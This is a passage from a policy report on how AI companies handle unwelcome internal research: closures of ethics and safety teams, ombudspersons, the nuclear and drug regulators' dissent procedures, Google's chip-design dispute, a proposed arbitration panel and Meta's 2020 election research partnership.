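The case is good evidence that such a promise gives researchers little protection, since Google could set the rules, judge its own compliance and later change course without telling anyone outside. It is much less useful for estimating how often Google suppresses research. Even if all three papers that Reuters identified in 2020 were among the 200 on responsible AI, they would be only 1.5 percent of that total, and nobody knows how many other authors received similar requests. Google could resolve much of this uncertainty, without revealing the papers' contents, by publishing a yearly count of the papers its reviewers approved,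 delayed, changed and refused, with the reason for each decision, and having an outside auditor check the figures.

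## Company case histories: separate ethics and safety teams

When Google reorganised in 2021, it gave its ethics researchers a new manager but kept control of what they published. Several other technology companies have set up ethics or safety teams, then closed or moved them within a few years. As far as outsiders can tell, the teams had little or no formal protection against being closed or moved.

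### What would make a team separate

Putting researchers in their own department doesn't make them independent if product managers can still control them indirectly. Four protections would make that harder.

The head of the team would report to the board, which would set that person's pay and have to approve any dismissal. This helps only if the directors are willing to oppose the chief executive.

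The team would also have a budget, fixed in advance, for staff, data and, for work on large AI models, computing power. The company would have to say how it measures the budget and when it will pay it, or nobody could tell whether the team had received it.

The team's head would need the authority to publish papers after checks for privacy, security and trade secrets, without approval from anyone responsible for sales or public relations.

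Finally, the company would agree not to close, merge or move the team for a fixed period, perhaps five years, unless the board voted for the change and published its reasons.

Leaving out one protection can defeat the others. Suppose the company with the homework tutor gives its researchers every protection except the one against reorganisation. They finish the study and send it to the head of the team for release. The company then merges the team with the tutor's product group, whose manager asks for another six months of analysis. If the company had instead left out the fixed budget, it could have prevented the study by refusing to pay for the exam data.

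Companies rarely publish their internal charters, so the teams below may have had protections that outsiders don't know about.

| Team | What it was for | Known protection | What happened | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, machine-learning ethics | Studying harm from Twitter's algorithms and sharing the results | None | New owner dismissed nearly all of it in November 2022 | Heavy financial losses |
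| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | Helping product teams apply the company's AI principles | None | Shrunk in 2022, closed in March 2023 | Moving the work into product teams, during wider job cuts |
| Meta, Responsible AI | Reducing problems such as bias in Meta's AI | None | Split up in November 2023 | Bringing staff closer to products |
| OpenAI, Superalignment | Controlling AI that is smarter than people | A promised share of computing power; a co-leader on the board until November 2023 | Closed in May 2024 | Combining safety work with other research |
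| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | Advising on preparation for advanced AI | None | Closed in October 2024 | None given in its public statement |
| OpenAI, economic research | Studying AI's effects on the economy | None | Still exists; at least two people left in 2025 | The team's scope has grown |
| Google DeepMind, AI Responsibility | Testing models for dangers and studying their effects on users | None, beyond its leader's assurances | Transfer to global affairs, announced in August 2026 | Giving responsibility teams more influence |

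### Twitter, Microsoft and Meta

Twitter's team published findings that embarrassed the company. In 2021 it tested the tool that chose which part of a photo to show in people's feeds, and found that the tool favoured women over men and, to a smaller extent, white people over Black people. Twitter published the study and largely stopped cropping photos automatically on phones. Later that year, Twitter researchers reported that the company's ranking algorithm amplified right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones in six of the seven countries they examined, and said they didn't know why.

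No known report describes managers trying to stop either study, so nobody can say whether the team could have published over their objections. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and dismissed about half its staff a week later, including all but one member of the ethics team. Musk said the company was losing more than $4 million a day. Twitter's head of trust and safety said that department had lost only about 15 percent of its staff, which suggests that the new management considered the ethics researchers dispensable, though not necessarily that it feared what they would publish.

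The evidence of commercial pressure is clearer at Microsoft. Platformer reported in March 2023 that the Ethics and Society team had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. In a recorded meeting about the reorganisation, a vice president told the team that senior executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. Microsoft closed the remaining team while cutting 10,000 jobs overall. It kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's internal rules.

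The Microsoft team mostly gave private advice. It warned in a memo that an image generator could copy living artists' styles and threaten their livelihoods. Former employees said Microsoft did not adopt the safeguards they proposed, while the company said it had changed the tool. The team's job was to influence products rather than inform the public, so outsiders learned of the memo from Platformer. A right to publish might have helped artists more than keeping the team would have.

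Meta moved most of its Responsible AI staff to the group building generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Journalists reported at the time that the team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other departments before it could change anything. The best-known allegations of suppressed research at Meta concern studies of children and mental health and don't centre on this team, so keeping it open would probably not have brought those studies to light.

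### The promise of 20 percent

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the computing power used to train and test AI models. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to that share. OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter and allotted the team far less. When the team asked for more between reviews, senior managers routinely refused.

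One of those people said that OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20 percent. If the company had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, it might have been promising 20,000 in each of the four years, 5,000 a year, or 1,000 to 2,000 a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it closed the team after ten months. Tech Brew, summarising an investigation by the New Yorker, puts the team's actual share at 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware.

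The team also relied on the standing of one of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI who sat on its board. In November 2023 Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever lost his board seat and never resumed work at the company. Kahn's sources said the team then had nobody with enough influence to argue for its compute. Most thought the shortage worsened after the dispute, but one said it had existed from the start.

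A formal reporting line to the board might not have saved the team, because several directors who had opposed Altman also left. A contract with an outside funder that set the team's budget as a number of chips per quarter would have been harder to ignore.

Sutskever formally left in May 2024. The team's other leader, Jan Leike, resigned two days later and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the company would merge their work into its broader research.

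Superalignment published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. OpenAI is not known to have blocked any of the team's papers, but one of Kahn's sources said that the shortage of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas. A company can limit what its researchers find by refusing them resources, without rejecting a paper that someone could leak.

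### OpenAI's economists

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on how well the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that the company disbanded the team when its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024. Brundage had complained about limits on publishing, but his role had also been narrowing as OpenAI hired senior policy experts. Meyer notes that this often happens to early employees of growing companies, so the closure may have had little to do with the publishing limits.

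The team's economists moved under Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, OpenAI's first chief economist. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, known for political damage control. If a study showed that ChatGPT was destroying jobs, it would therefore reach an executive responsible for OpenAI's relations with governments and the public.

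In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reproduces part of the article, which relied on four anonymous people close to the situation. They said this reluctance had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team. One was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025 after concluding that it had become difficult to publish high-quality research. In a parting message, he described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for OpenAI.

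Cunningham declined to comment to WIRED, and OpenAI said it had only widened the team's scope. After the departure, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a memo that they could still discuss hard subjects. But he argued that OpenAI was more than a research institution. He wrote that because it puts AI into the world, others expect it to take responsibility for the outcomes and "build the solutions" as well as raise problems.

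Kwon's argument reasonably describes a company's duties, but it is a poor rule for deciding what to publish. An economist who finds that a customer-service agent has eliminated 30,000 jobs may not know how to replace them. If the paper has to wait for a solution, workers and legislators lose time they could use to look for one themselves. OpenAI could publish the finding first and its proposals later. The memo did not say that papers must include solutions, though a cautious manager could easily read it that way.

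The sources' agreement makes the account more credible than a single complaint would be, although the sources may have relied on the same information. The account would be much stronger if it identified a finished paper that OpenAI had refused to release, because "difficult to publish" could mean anything from a veto to slow review or a disagreement over quality.

OpenAI has published some economic research that is awkward for the company. In 2023 its researchers estimated that AI language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80 percent of American workers. In September 2025, the month Cunningham left, the company released a large study of how people use ChatGPT, with Cunningham among its authors. Gizmodo mentions a later finding, from about the time of WIRED's report, that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. That result favors a company that sells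 AI to businesses, and readers can't tell whether the team also had less favorable ones.

The team has since brought in more outsiders. OpenAI lists three part-time economists in residence, three visiting graduate students and a first group of 14 projects led by outside researchers. One of those researchers is Edward Miguel of the University of California, Berkeley, who has long campaigned for greater transparency in social science. Academics with university jobs can more easily stop working with a company that interferes with their research. But they still depend on OpenAI for data, and they would have little independence if it had the final say over their papers.

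### Google moves its responsibility team

In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was moving about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, its lobbying and public policy division. The AI Responsibility team tests whether Google's models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically. The transfer was due to finish in early September.

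The Journal's reporter, Erin Woo, had seen the internal email announcing the move. *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that staff told managers the move would weaken their independence and narrow their view of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but managers refused. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) adds a concern that the team would be less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models.

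Google said that bringing its responsibility teams together would give them more influence over the safety of its models and products. Helen King, the DeepMind vice president who leads the team, promised staff that their field of work and headcount would stay the same and that they would keep their access to DeepMind and its computing infrastructure, according to the Russian technology site iXBT.com. She also said that publishing research externally would remain important and that the company would support it.

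The transfer could help the team because its new division doesn't build Gemini, so a manager trying to meet a launch date may have less power over it. But the team now depends on people in global affairs whose job is to defend the company, and they have their own reasons to dislike bad news. If the team found that heavy use of Gemini made teenagers lonelier, the division's lobbyists might have to explain the result to legislators considering restrictions on chatbots.

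Two years earlier, Google gave a similar reason for the opposite arrangement. In *Building for our AI future*, in April 2024, Pichai told employees that Google was moving the Responsible AI teams in its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He said other responsibility teams had recently joined a central trust and safety group. BTW Media's *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog* describes one such change, in which 90 percent of the Responsible Innovation team moved to trust and safety and the rest stayed.

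Both explanations may have been sincere, since Google now puts Gemini into many more products and might need a more central safety team. But if moving researchers closer to the model builders and moving them further away can both count as increasing their influence, the stated reason doesn't help outsiders predict what will happen to unwelcome findings.

King's assurance on publication is the most relevant to research independence, and also the vaguest. It includes no deadline and doesn't specify who would settle a dispute. By early December 2026 there was no known case of global affairs blocking one of the team's papers, but the team had been part of global affairs for only about three months. A yearly count of reviewed papers would also help here, if it included the year before the transfer.

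### Bodies above management

Some AI companies have set up bodies that can overrule or replace executives. None of these bodies is known to have secured the publication of a disputed research finding.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors, can delay the release of an AI model. If a researcher's safety test finds a problem with a model, the committee could delay its release until the problem is fixed, but the public might never learn of the test. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has less direct influence. Its trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, can elect some of Anthropic's directors. They could choose people who care about open research, but the trustees have no known role in deciding whether a paper is published.

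DeepMind spent years seeking a legal structure that would give it more independence from Google, which bought it in 2014. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* describes the failure of that effort, which became public in 2021. Independence would have let DeepMind's own leaders set its publication policy, but given Carlini's complaints about them, they might have tightened it anyway.

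Even a director can come under pressure over a paper. Meyer recalls that Altman criticised Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, for coauthoring a study that implicitly criticised the company. Toner left the board after the failed attempt to remove Altman, but the study stayed public. OpenAI had no power to withhold it because she worked at a university research centre.

### Unfavourable findings at Anthropic

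Anthropic's societal impacts team is the best counterexample among AI developers. In 2023 its researchers asked the company's Claude 2 model to make hypothetical decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, about people who differed only in age, sex or race. Without corrective instructions, the model tended to favour women and non-white people and to disadvantage older people. In another study that year, an Anthropic model's answers were closest to opinions in the United States and some European and South American countries.

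In January 2026, Anthropic researchers published a more commercially awkward result, given that the company earns much of its money from AI that writes code. They asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming tool, with or without help from an AI assistant. Those who had the assistant scored 50 percent on a later quiz, compared with 67 percent for the others.

These papers are evidence that Anthropic's managers tolerate some unwelcome findings. They are weaker evidence that its researchers could publish against the managers' wishes, because there is no public record of anyone trying to block the papers. Like Google's work on deceptive AI, they may also make the company look responsible.

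### Why integration may work better

Some of the companies' reasons for closing separate teams are worth considering. A researcher who works alongside engineers can see a problem early, run tests on unreleased models and suggest a fix while it is still easy to make. A separate team may receive the model a week before launch, when almost any objection means an expensive delay. Engineers may also resent critics who don't share responsibility for making the product work.

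In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes made this kind of case for folding Superalignment into the company's wider research, but agreed that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would prioritize safety enough. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, likewise argued that safety work needed "a very tight feedback loop" with the development of models. Superalignment's separation had left it without allies, but it still needed managers' permission to use chips, so it had some of the disadvantages of both separation and integration.

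The argument for integration is persuasive if the aim is a safer product. It is weaker for publication, because an integrated researcher's manager usually has a launch date to meet and may also decide on the researcher's promotion. Everyone may be satisfied if the company repairs a fault the researcher finds, but if it decides the repair would cost too much, the researcher needs a way to tell the public without relying on that manager.

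A company could combine the two arrangements by placing researchers with the product team, with full access to its models and data, while having someone outside that team set their pay and approve their papers. Twitter's photo-cropping study came close to the result this is meant to achieve, since its findings changed the product and were made public. But that depended on managers who were willing to listen, and it ended when the company was sold.

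### What a closure can prove

Companies close teams for many reasons, so a closure is weak evidence that a company suppresses research. Suppose, using invented figures, that companies that suppress research have a 30 percent chance of closing their ethics teams in a given year, and that other companies have a 20 percent chance because they sometimes cut costs. An outsider who thought there was a 50 percent chance of suppression should raise that estimate only to 60 percent after learning of a closure. The true difference between the two groups could be even smaller during mass layoffs.

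Closing a team doesn't necessarily end its research. Reassigned staff can keep publishing from their new departments, and those who leave may do similar work elsewhere, as Leike did at Anthropic. Measuring how much research is lost would require following each researcher for several years and comparing their papers with those of colleagues whose teams stayed open. Journalists usually report the closure without tracking what the researchers do afterward.

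A team's survival is equally weak evidence of its independence. OpenAI's economic research team gained staff and outside partners after former members reportedly found it harder to publish there. A company that wants to avoid a scandal may prefer to keep a team and steer it towards uncontroversial subjects.

Drafts with reviewers' changes, emails explaining why a paper must not be published, or a list of abandoned studies would be much better evidence. The Google disputes of 2020 and 2021 produced such documents. No such record of a blocked paper has become public for the teams that Twitter, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI closed.

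## Ombudspersons and independent adjudication of disputed papers

Even in a well-protected team, researchers and managers can disagree about a paper. An ombudsperson must then mediate the dispute, or an adjudicator must rule on it.

### What an ombudsperson can do

The International Ombuds Association, the profession's main body, bases its standards on four principles: independence, impartiality, informality and confidentiality (MacAllister, 2022, *Comparison Table for IOA Standards of Practice*). Informality limits an ombuds office's power the most. Oregon State University Ombuds' *Standards of Practice and Code of Ethics* restricts the office to informal ways of resolving disputes, and the University of California Ombuds Offices list adjudication and formal investigation among the things they cannot do.

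Suppose the researchers who studied the homework tutor take their blocked paper to an ombudsperson. With their permission, the ombudsperson could ask the senior scientist whether a sentence about the study's limitations could replace another six months of analysis. If the scientist had not thought of that, the question might settle the dispute in an afternoon. But the ombudsperson cannot make the company publish if it wants to keep the result quiet until the schools have signed.

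Confidentiality makes an ombuds office safer to approach. According to UC Santa Cruz Ombuds' *Standards of Practice*, ombudspersons keep no permanent records about visitors and share nothing without permission, unless they see an imminent threat of serious harm. But an office without such records can't easily prove that it has helped get any disputed papers published.

An ombuds office's independence depends partly on whom it reports to. In January 2026 the International Ombuds Association proposed revisions under which the office would report to the highest level of senior leadership needed to ensure its independence. At an AI company that might be the chief executive, who may also want to stop the disputed paper. The International Ombuds Association reported that the American Bar Association urged states in February 2026 to pass a model law on these offices. The law would work alongside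 the International Ombuds Association's standards, so it would not give ombudspersons the power to decide disputes.

### Proposals for AI companies

The "Right to Warn" letter, the demands of DeepMind's unionising staff and Alex Turner's plan for a review body all go beyond ordinary management channels, but none is known to give anyone outside management the final say over a disputed paper.

The Guild of European Research-Intensive Universities has called for a European ombudsperson to defend academic freedom. Research Professional News says the office would act as a public watchdog over ministries and universities. A version for companies would need a legal right to see their unpublished research. Universities' critics seldom need such a right because academics can usually publish without permission.

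### The nuclear regulator's programme

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has one of the most detailed procedures for technical dissent. Its staff can file a "differing professional opinion" against an established agency position. The rules, which the NRC (2023) last revised in July 2023, work as follows:

1. The employee normally discusses the disagreement informally first, then files a form that explains the agency's position, the employee's own view and the likely consequences if the agency doesn't change course. Someone who wants confidentiality can file through a manager.
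2. A programme manager screens the form within 10 business days and may try to broker an agreement.
3. The agency appoints a panel, normally of three people, including one from a list the dissenter supplies. The chair cannot be the dissenter's immediate supervisor or that person's boss. Where possible, the agency leaves out anyone who helped form the disputed position.
4. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with the dissenter, examines the evidence and reports within 75 business days. It should ignore the dissenter's motives and qualifications.
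5. A senior manager decides within 30 business days of receiving the report, but doesn't have to follow it.
6. An employee who loses has 15 business days to appeal to the agency's executive director or, in some cases, its commissioners. Contractors cannot appeal.
7. When the case closes, the dissenter can ask for the file to become public. Management decides what to release, although anyone can also request the file under freedom of information law.

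The agency aims to decide a case within 135 business days and an appeal within 77. Including the time allowed for filing an appeal, the total is 227 business days, or about 45 weeks. Managers can grant extensions.

An AI company could usefully copy the rules that let the dissenter nominate a panel member and agree on the summary of their argument. The agreed summary makes it harder for the panel to answer a weaker argument than the one the dissenter made. The company should not copy the choice of decision-maker, who normally runs the office that issued the disputed document. Even if the panel is impartial, that manager may have to admit a mistake by their own staff to side with the dissenter.

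Few people use the programme. The NRC (2014) counted 28 cases since 2004, of which 24 had reached a decision and one had been withdrawn. There is no known published figure for how often dissenters win. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice* describes two panels that agreed with dissenters. One supported an employee who argued that the agency had wrongly penalised the Cooper plant in Nebraska, which suggests that panels will sometimes find the agency too strict. In a separate case, Michael Peck, a former inspector at California's Diablo Canyon plant, argued that the plant should shut down until the agency had established that it could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The agency rejected his dissent and his appeal in 2014, but it released the file, so outsiders could judge his argument.

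### Fear of using it

Dissenters may avoid formal dissent processes because they settle disagreements informally or because they fear for their careers. NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) includes the agency's internal study of reprisals. The share of staff who thought it safe to speak up rose from 45 percent in 1998 to 77 percent in 2015. In 2015, about 62 percent were willing to use the formal processes and about 15 percent were not. Of those unwilling, 82 percent cited negative consequences, or about one in eight of all those surveyed.

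People who had filed objections were more negative. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a survey in which three quarters of them reported poor performance reviews afterwards and 63 percent felt excluded from work. Only 32 percent thought the agency had fully considered their views. These people had probably used a related process for objecting to draft documents. The inspector general audited that process in 2010 and found that several employees' ratings fell immediately after they objected, but could not establish that the objections caused the drop.

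The evidence on differing professional opinions themselves is thinner. Utility Dive reported that every filer who answered a 2016 survey felt excluded from work and passed over for promotion. But the agency redacted the number of respondents, and Lochbaum (2018) warns in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* that there may have been only one. People with bad experiences may also be more likely to answer such surveys. The agency concluded that its data did not prove reprisals were pervasive, but that the perception of them might keep people quiet.

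The agency has tried repeatedly to fix the programme. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000) found it slow and inconsistently run. In 2019 the NRC collected staff complaints and drafted reforms, and the 2023 rules added the early attempt at agreement. Former commissioners, managers and staff were still discussing improvements at a Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) workshop in June 2025. An AI company that copied the procedure could therefore expect to work on it for years before its researchers trusted it.

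### The drug regulator's procedure

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also lets its scientists appeal against decisions they think are scientifically wrong. They start with the procedure in their own centre, such as the one that reviews drugs, and can then appeal to the commissioner's office. A board led by the agency's chief scientist advises the commissioner, who decides. The board concentrates on whether the centre gave the dissent a fair hearing, whereas a panel at the nuclear regulator examines the technical disagreement itself. (Complaints about political interference usually go elsewhere, to an agency's scientific integrity officer.)

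The best-known case concerned eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle disease. In 2016 Janet Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug centre, decided to approve it. Ellis Unger, whose office had reviewed the application, appealed because he thought the company had not shown that the drug worked. The acting chief scientist, Luciana Borio, shared many of his doubts, but the commissioner, Robert Califf, deferred to Woodcock. The FDA approved the drug and published the memos from both sides.

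Unger lost, but doctors could read his reasons. That is a good result for an advisory process in a drug dispute, because the agency could approve the drug and still publish the dissent. A company that wants to keep a paper secret can't compromise in this way, because publishing the file would reveal the findings.

### Google's chip-design dispute

The known case closest to adjudication at an AI company began with a paper that Google researchers, led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie, published in *Nature* in June 2021. They had trained an AI system by trial and error to arrange the components of a computer chip, and reported that in under six hours it produced layouts at least as good as those of human experts.

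Satrajit Chatterjee managed a Google team testing the method's commercial potential. Chatterjee (2023), *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial*, is his sworn account. In his team's experiments, the AI method did no better than simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes and mostly keeps the helpful ones. A member of the original project reproduced one set of these results. Chatterjee also alleges that Google tuned its method for each chip design but ran commercial rivals on default settings, and that it counted one rival program's crashes as defeats. He worried that exaggerated claims might mislead a chip-software company with which Google was discussing a $120 million cloud contract.

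Chatterjee wrote a rebuttal with colleagues and outside scientists. Their paper, *Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Design*, reported that an academic program called RePlAce did 26 percent better than Google's method on wiring length, with about 100,000 times less computation.

Google stood by the *Nature* paper and said it had investigated the rebuttal's claims and found the rebuttal below its standards for publication. In 2024 Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean argued that outside critics who tried to reproduce the method had skipped pre-training, in which the system learns from earlier chip designs, and had used far too little computing power. They also pointed out that Google had used the method in several generations of its own AI chips.

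These are serious arguments, but they don't settle the dispute. The blocked rebuttal did report an experiment with 48 hours of pre-training, though Google could still question how it was run. Google's use of the method is evidence that it works, but not that it beats the alternatives.

In about November 2021, the authors asked for permission to publish. According to Chatterjee, Jay Yagnik, a vice president, set up a "resolution committee" whose chair reported up to Dean, a coauthor of the *Nature* paper. Yagnik, who also reported to Dean, refused Chatterjee's request for a more independent committee. The chair said the committee would not consider whether the *Nature* authors had behaved improperly. The committee refused publication on 23 March 2022. Chatterjee said he would take the matter to Google's chief executive and the board of its parent company, and Google dismissed him that month.

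Google had already given Chatterjee a written warning in 2021 for making "uncredible claims" of fraud and academic misconduct. He says he therefore avoided the word "fraud" when he met the committee. A company may reasonably discipline someone who carelessly makes false accusations, but a committee cannot examine an allegation that the researcher is afraid to make. Chatterjee also alleges that the *Nature* paper skipped Google's usual internal review before submission. If so, Google held the unwelcome paper to a stricter procedure than the *Nature* paper.

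Chatterjee sued in May 2022 for whistleblower retaliation and wrongful dismissal. The court refused to throw out the case in 2023, but no judge or jury is known to have ruled on whether his allegations were true. In September 2023 *Nature* added a note to the paper, warning readers that critics had questioned its performance claims. In 2024 the journal removed the note and published an addendum with more detail from the authors. It did not retract the paper. The journal's decision counts in Google's favour, but its editors were reviewing the original paper, not deciding whether Google should have released the rebuttal.

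The rebuttal became public only because somebody leaked a draft. Chatterjee says he was not the source.

This case report can support only a narrow conclusion about procedure. If Chatterjee's account of the reporting lines is correct, the committee was not independent, whichever side was right about chips. His lawyers chose which emails to quote, and outsiders cannot check most of the experiments behind them. One case also cannot show how often such committees block sound papers.

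### How a binding panel would work

The model publication clause for employment contracts left disputes to a single outside arbitrator. A company with many disputed papers might prefer a standing panel of three, which could cover more kinds of expertise. Google's chip dispute is a useful test of the design.

**Appointment.** The company would choose one member, its researchers would elect another by secret ballot, and an outside body such as a scientific academy would appoint the chair. Each member would serve a single fixed term. Anyone who had recently worked for the company or a competitor, or who had a stake in the disputed research, would be ineligible. These rules would have excluded Dean and everyone who reported to him.

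The panel would see the draft, the reviewers' comments, and any data or code it needed to check a disputed passage. It could also ask how the company had reviewed favourable papers on the same subject. In Google's case, it could have found out whether the *Nature* paper had skipped internal review.

The company would have to prove one of the model clause's grounds: privacy, security or trade secrets. Google's objection was about quality, which is harder to judge. The panel could make authors correct a demonstrable error or disclose a limitation, such as the amount of pre-training, but it would not decide which chip-design method was better. Google could publish its reply on the same day and leave other engineers to test both claims.

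If the authors had submitted the rebuttal under the model clause on 1 November 2021, the 51-day limit would have required an answer by 22 December, three months before Google's committee refused publication. Fifty-one days is enough time to check the grounds for withholding a paper, but not to repeat large experiments.

**Refusal to comply.** The panel's decision would itself give the researcher permission to publish, so the company would not need to do anything. At the start of the case, the researcher would deposit the draft and its supporting tables with the panel, in case the company cut off access. If the company still threatened to sue, the researcher could ask a court to confirm the decision. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, US courts can reject an arbitrator's decision only on narrow grounds, such as corruption or evident bias. This works only if the company has agreed by contract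 to binding arbitration or a law requires it.

A company that won't go that far could set up an advisory panel and promise to publish any recommendation it rejects, with its reasons for the rejection. The panel could leave a paper's results out of its recommendation and still state that it found no valid ground for withholding the paper. Customers would at least learn that the company had withheld research.

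### Objections

Companies already show secrets to outside lawyers, auditors and arbitrators, who face penalties for leaks. They would worry about showing them to a panel, but its members could read the most sensitive material on company premises. The panel might also release a dangerous paper by mistake, which is a harder problem. To reduce that risk, it could take longer to review security papers and give the company a few days to seek an emergency court order before release.

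Delay is a reasonable concern. The nuclear regulator allows about 45 weeks for a case and an appeal, and an AI company might have replaced the model by then. Fixed deadlines would help. The workload should be manageable because the panel would hear only disputes that researchers and reviewers could not settle. If 20 papers a year each required three members to work for three days, the total would be 180 working days, less than one full-time job.

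The company would probably have to pay for the panel, and members might favour whoever could hire them again. Alexander Colvin's 2011 study of employment arbitration in the United States found that employees won less often when their employer had used the same arbitrator before. The arbitrators may have been biased, or experienced employers may have settled the cases they expected to lose. Limiting members to one term would remove the hope of reappointment, and several AI companies could pay into a common fund so that no member depended on a single company. The panel could also publish how often each member sided with the company. A member who did so in 19 out of 20 cases might be biased, or might have seen 19 papers with real security problems, so the outside body would need to read a sample of the decisions before judging which.

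## An observed partnership: Meta's 2020 election study

An adjudicator steps in only after researchers have written a paper and their managers have objected to it. A company can also give people it doesn't employ the final say before the research begins. Meta, then called Facebook, did this in 2020 for a study of how Facebook and Instagram affected the US presidential election. It also invited Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, to watch the work and publish an assessment, so the arrangement is unusually well documented.

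### What each side controlled

The founders of Social Science One, which sets up research partnerships between companies and universities, recommended professors Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University to Meta, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. Stroud and Tucker then chose 15 more academics, and Meta could not veto their choices.

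Facebook (2020) announced the main terms that August. It would not pay the academics, restrict their questions or conclusions, or stop them from publishing. It could review each paper before publication, but only to remove confidential or personal information. Sponsors of clinical trials often have a similar right. Meta paid for the research, including participants' fees and surveys by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The academics took no money from Meta for themselves or for student assistants.

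Both sides also pre-registered the studies, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. A registry kept the plans private until the papers came out. Readers can therefore check whether the papers left out the results of any planned analysis, which they can almost never do with a company's internal research.

| Decision | Who had the final say |
|---|---|
| Which changes to the platforms to test | Meta could refuse |
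| Which data to provide | Meta |
| Research design and methods | The academics, within those limits |
| Order of the papers | Both sides, with Meta guiding the choice |
| Wording and conclusions | A few academics named as core authors of each paper |
| Publication | The academics, after Meta's review for confidential and personal information |
| Meta's public statements about the results | Meta |

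The academics could have got the raw data by becoming temporary Meta employees, as outsiders who work with social media companies often do. Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* reports that they refused in order to stay independent. Meta's staff therefore handled individual users' records, while the academics checked the code and watched the results on shared screens. The academics could rerun some analyses on data without identifying details, but they couldn't search the raw records for something nobody had planned to look for.

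### "Independence by permission"

Wagner, whose title was rapporteur, took no salary from Meta and would not coauthor any of the papers. In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), he said he sat through more than 500 hours of meetings, conducted 41 interviews, and read emails, drafts and journals' reviews.

Wagner's commentary in *Science* called the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but argued that the project should not be a model for others because it had produced "independence by permission from Meta". He judged the project against several conditions for truly independent research. It failed two, because Meta funded the study and the academics had no raw data. It partly met two others, which require outside researchers to learn how the platform works from people inside it and to guide the order of the work.

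From the start, the academics could run only the experiments Meta allowed. They could test what happened when people left Facebook or saw posts in a different order. Some also wanted to invent new features that might reduce political hostility, but Meta would not allow it. A study with that restriction can show whether an existing feature does harm, but not whether the company could have built a better one.

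Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer what they knew. In one episode that fits this description, a team of academics asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data. When an academic objected that Meta had said no, the researcher explained that another paper in the project was using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether Meta's staff had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other, but either way, academics can request only data they know about.

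Meta's researchers also recommended finishing the experiments first, and told Wagner that they expected these to show the smallest effects. The company could therefore expect reassuring first headlines. The choice also had an innocent reason, since the experiments were the easiest papers to analyse and *Science* was more likely to accept them. The academics agreed to the order. Wagner pointed out that they could have started with a paper that broadly described political information on Facebook. Its lead author was an assistant professor who needed the paper for tenure.

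The academics replied that they had the final say over the papers' conclusions, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Facebook's Algorithm Is 'Influential' but Doesn't Necessarily Change Beliefs, Researchers Say*. Two of them, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), later defended the project against a broader criticism in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*. They agreed that companies have too much power over access to data, but denied that the project had let Meta control how the variables were coded. The critics answered in *Reply to González-Bailón et al* that findings are hard to replicate when academics rely on a platform's own categories and classifiers.

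Each side has a point. The academics reviewed and approved the code that turned Meta's records into tables, so Meta did not have sole control. But some analyses used measures that Meta had built for its own purposes, such as predictions of users' political leanings, and outsiders would struggle to find errors in those measures.

### Whether unwelcome results came out

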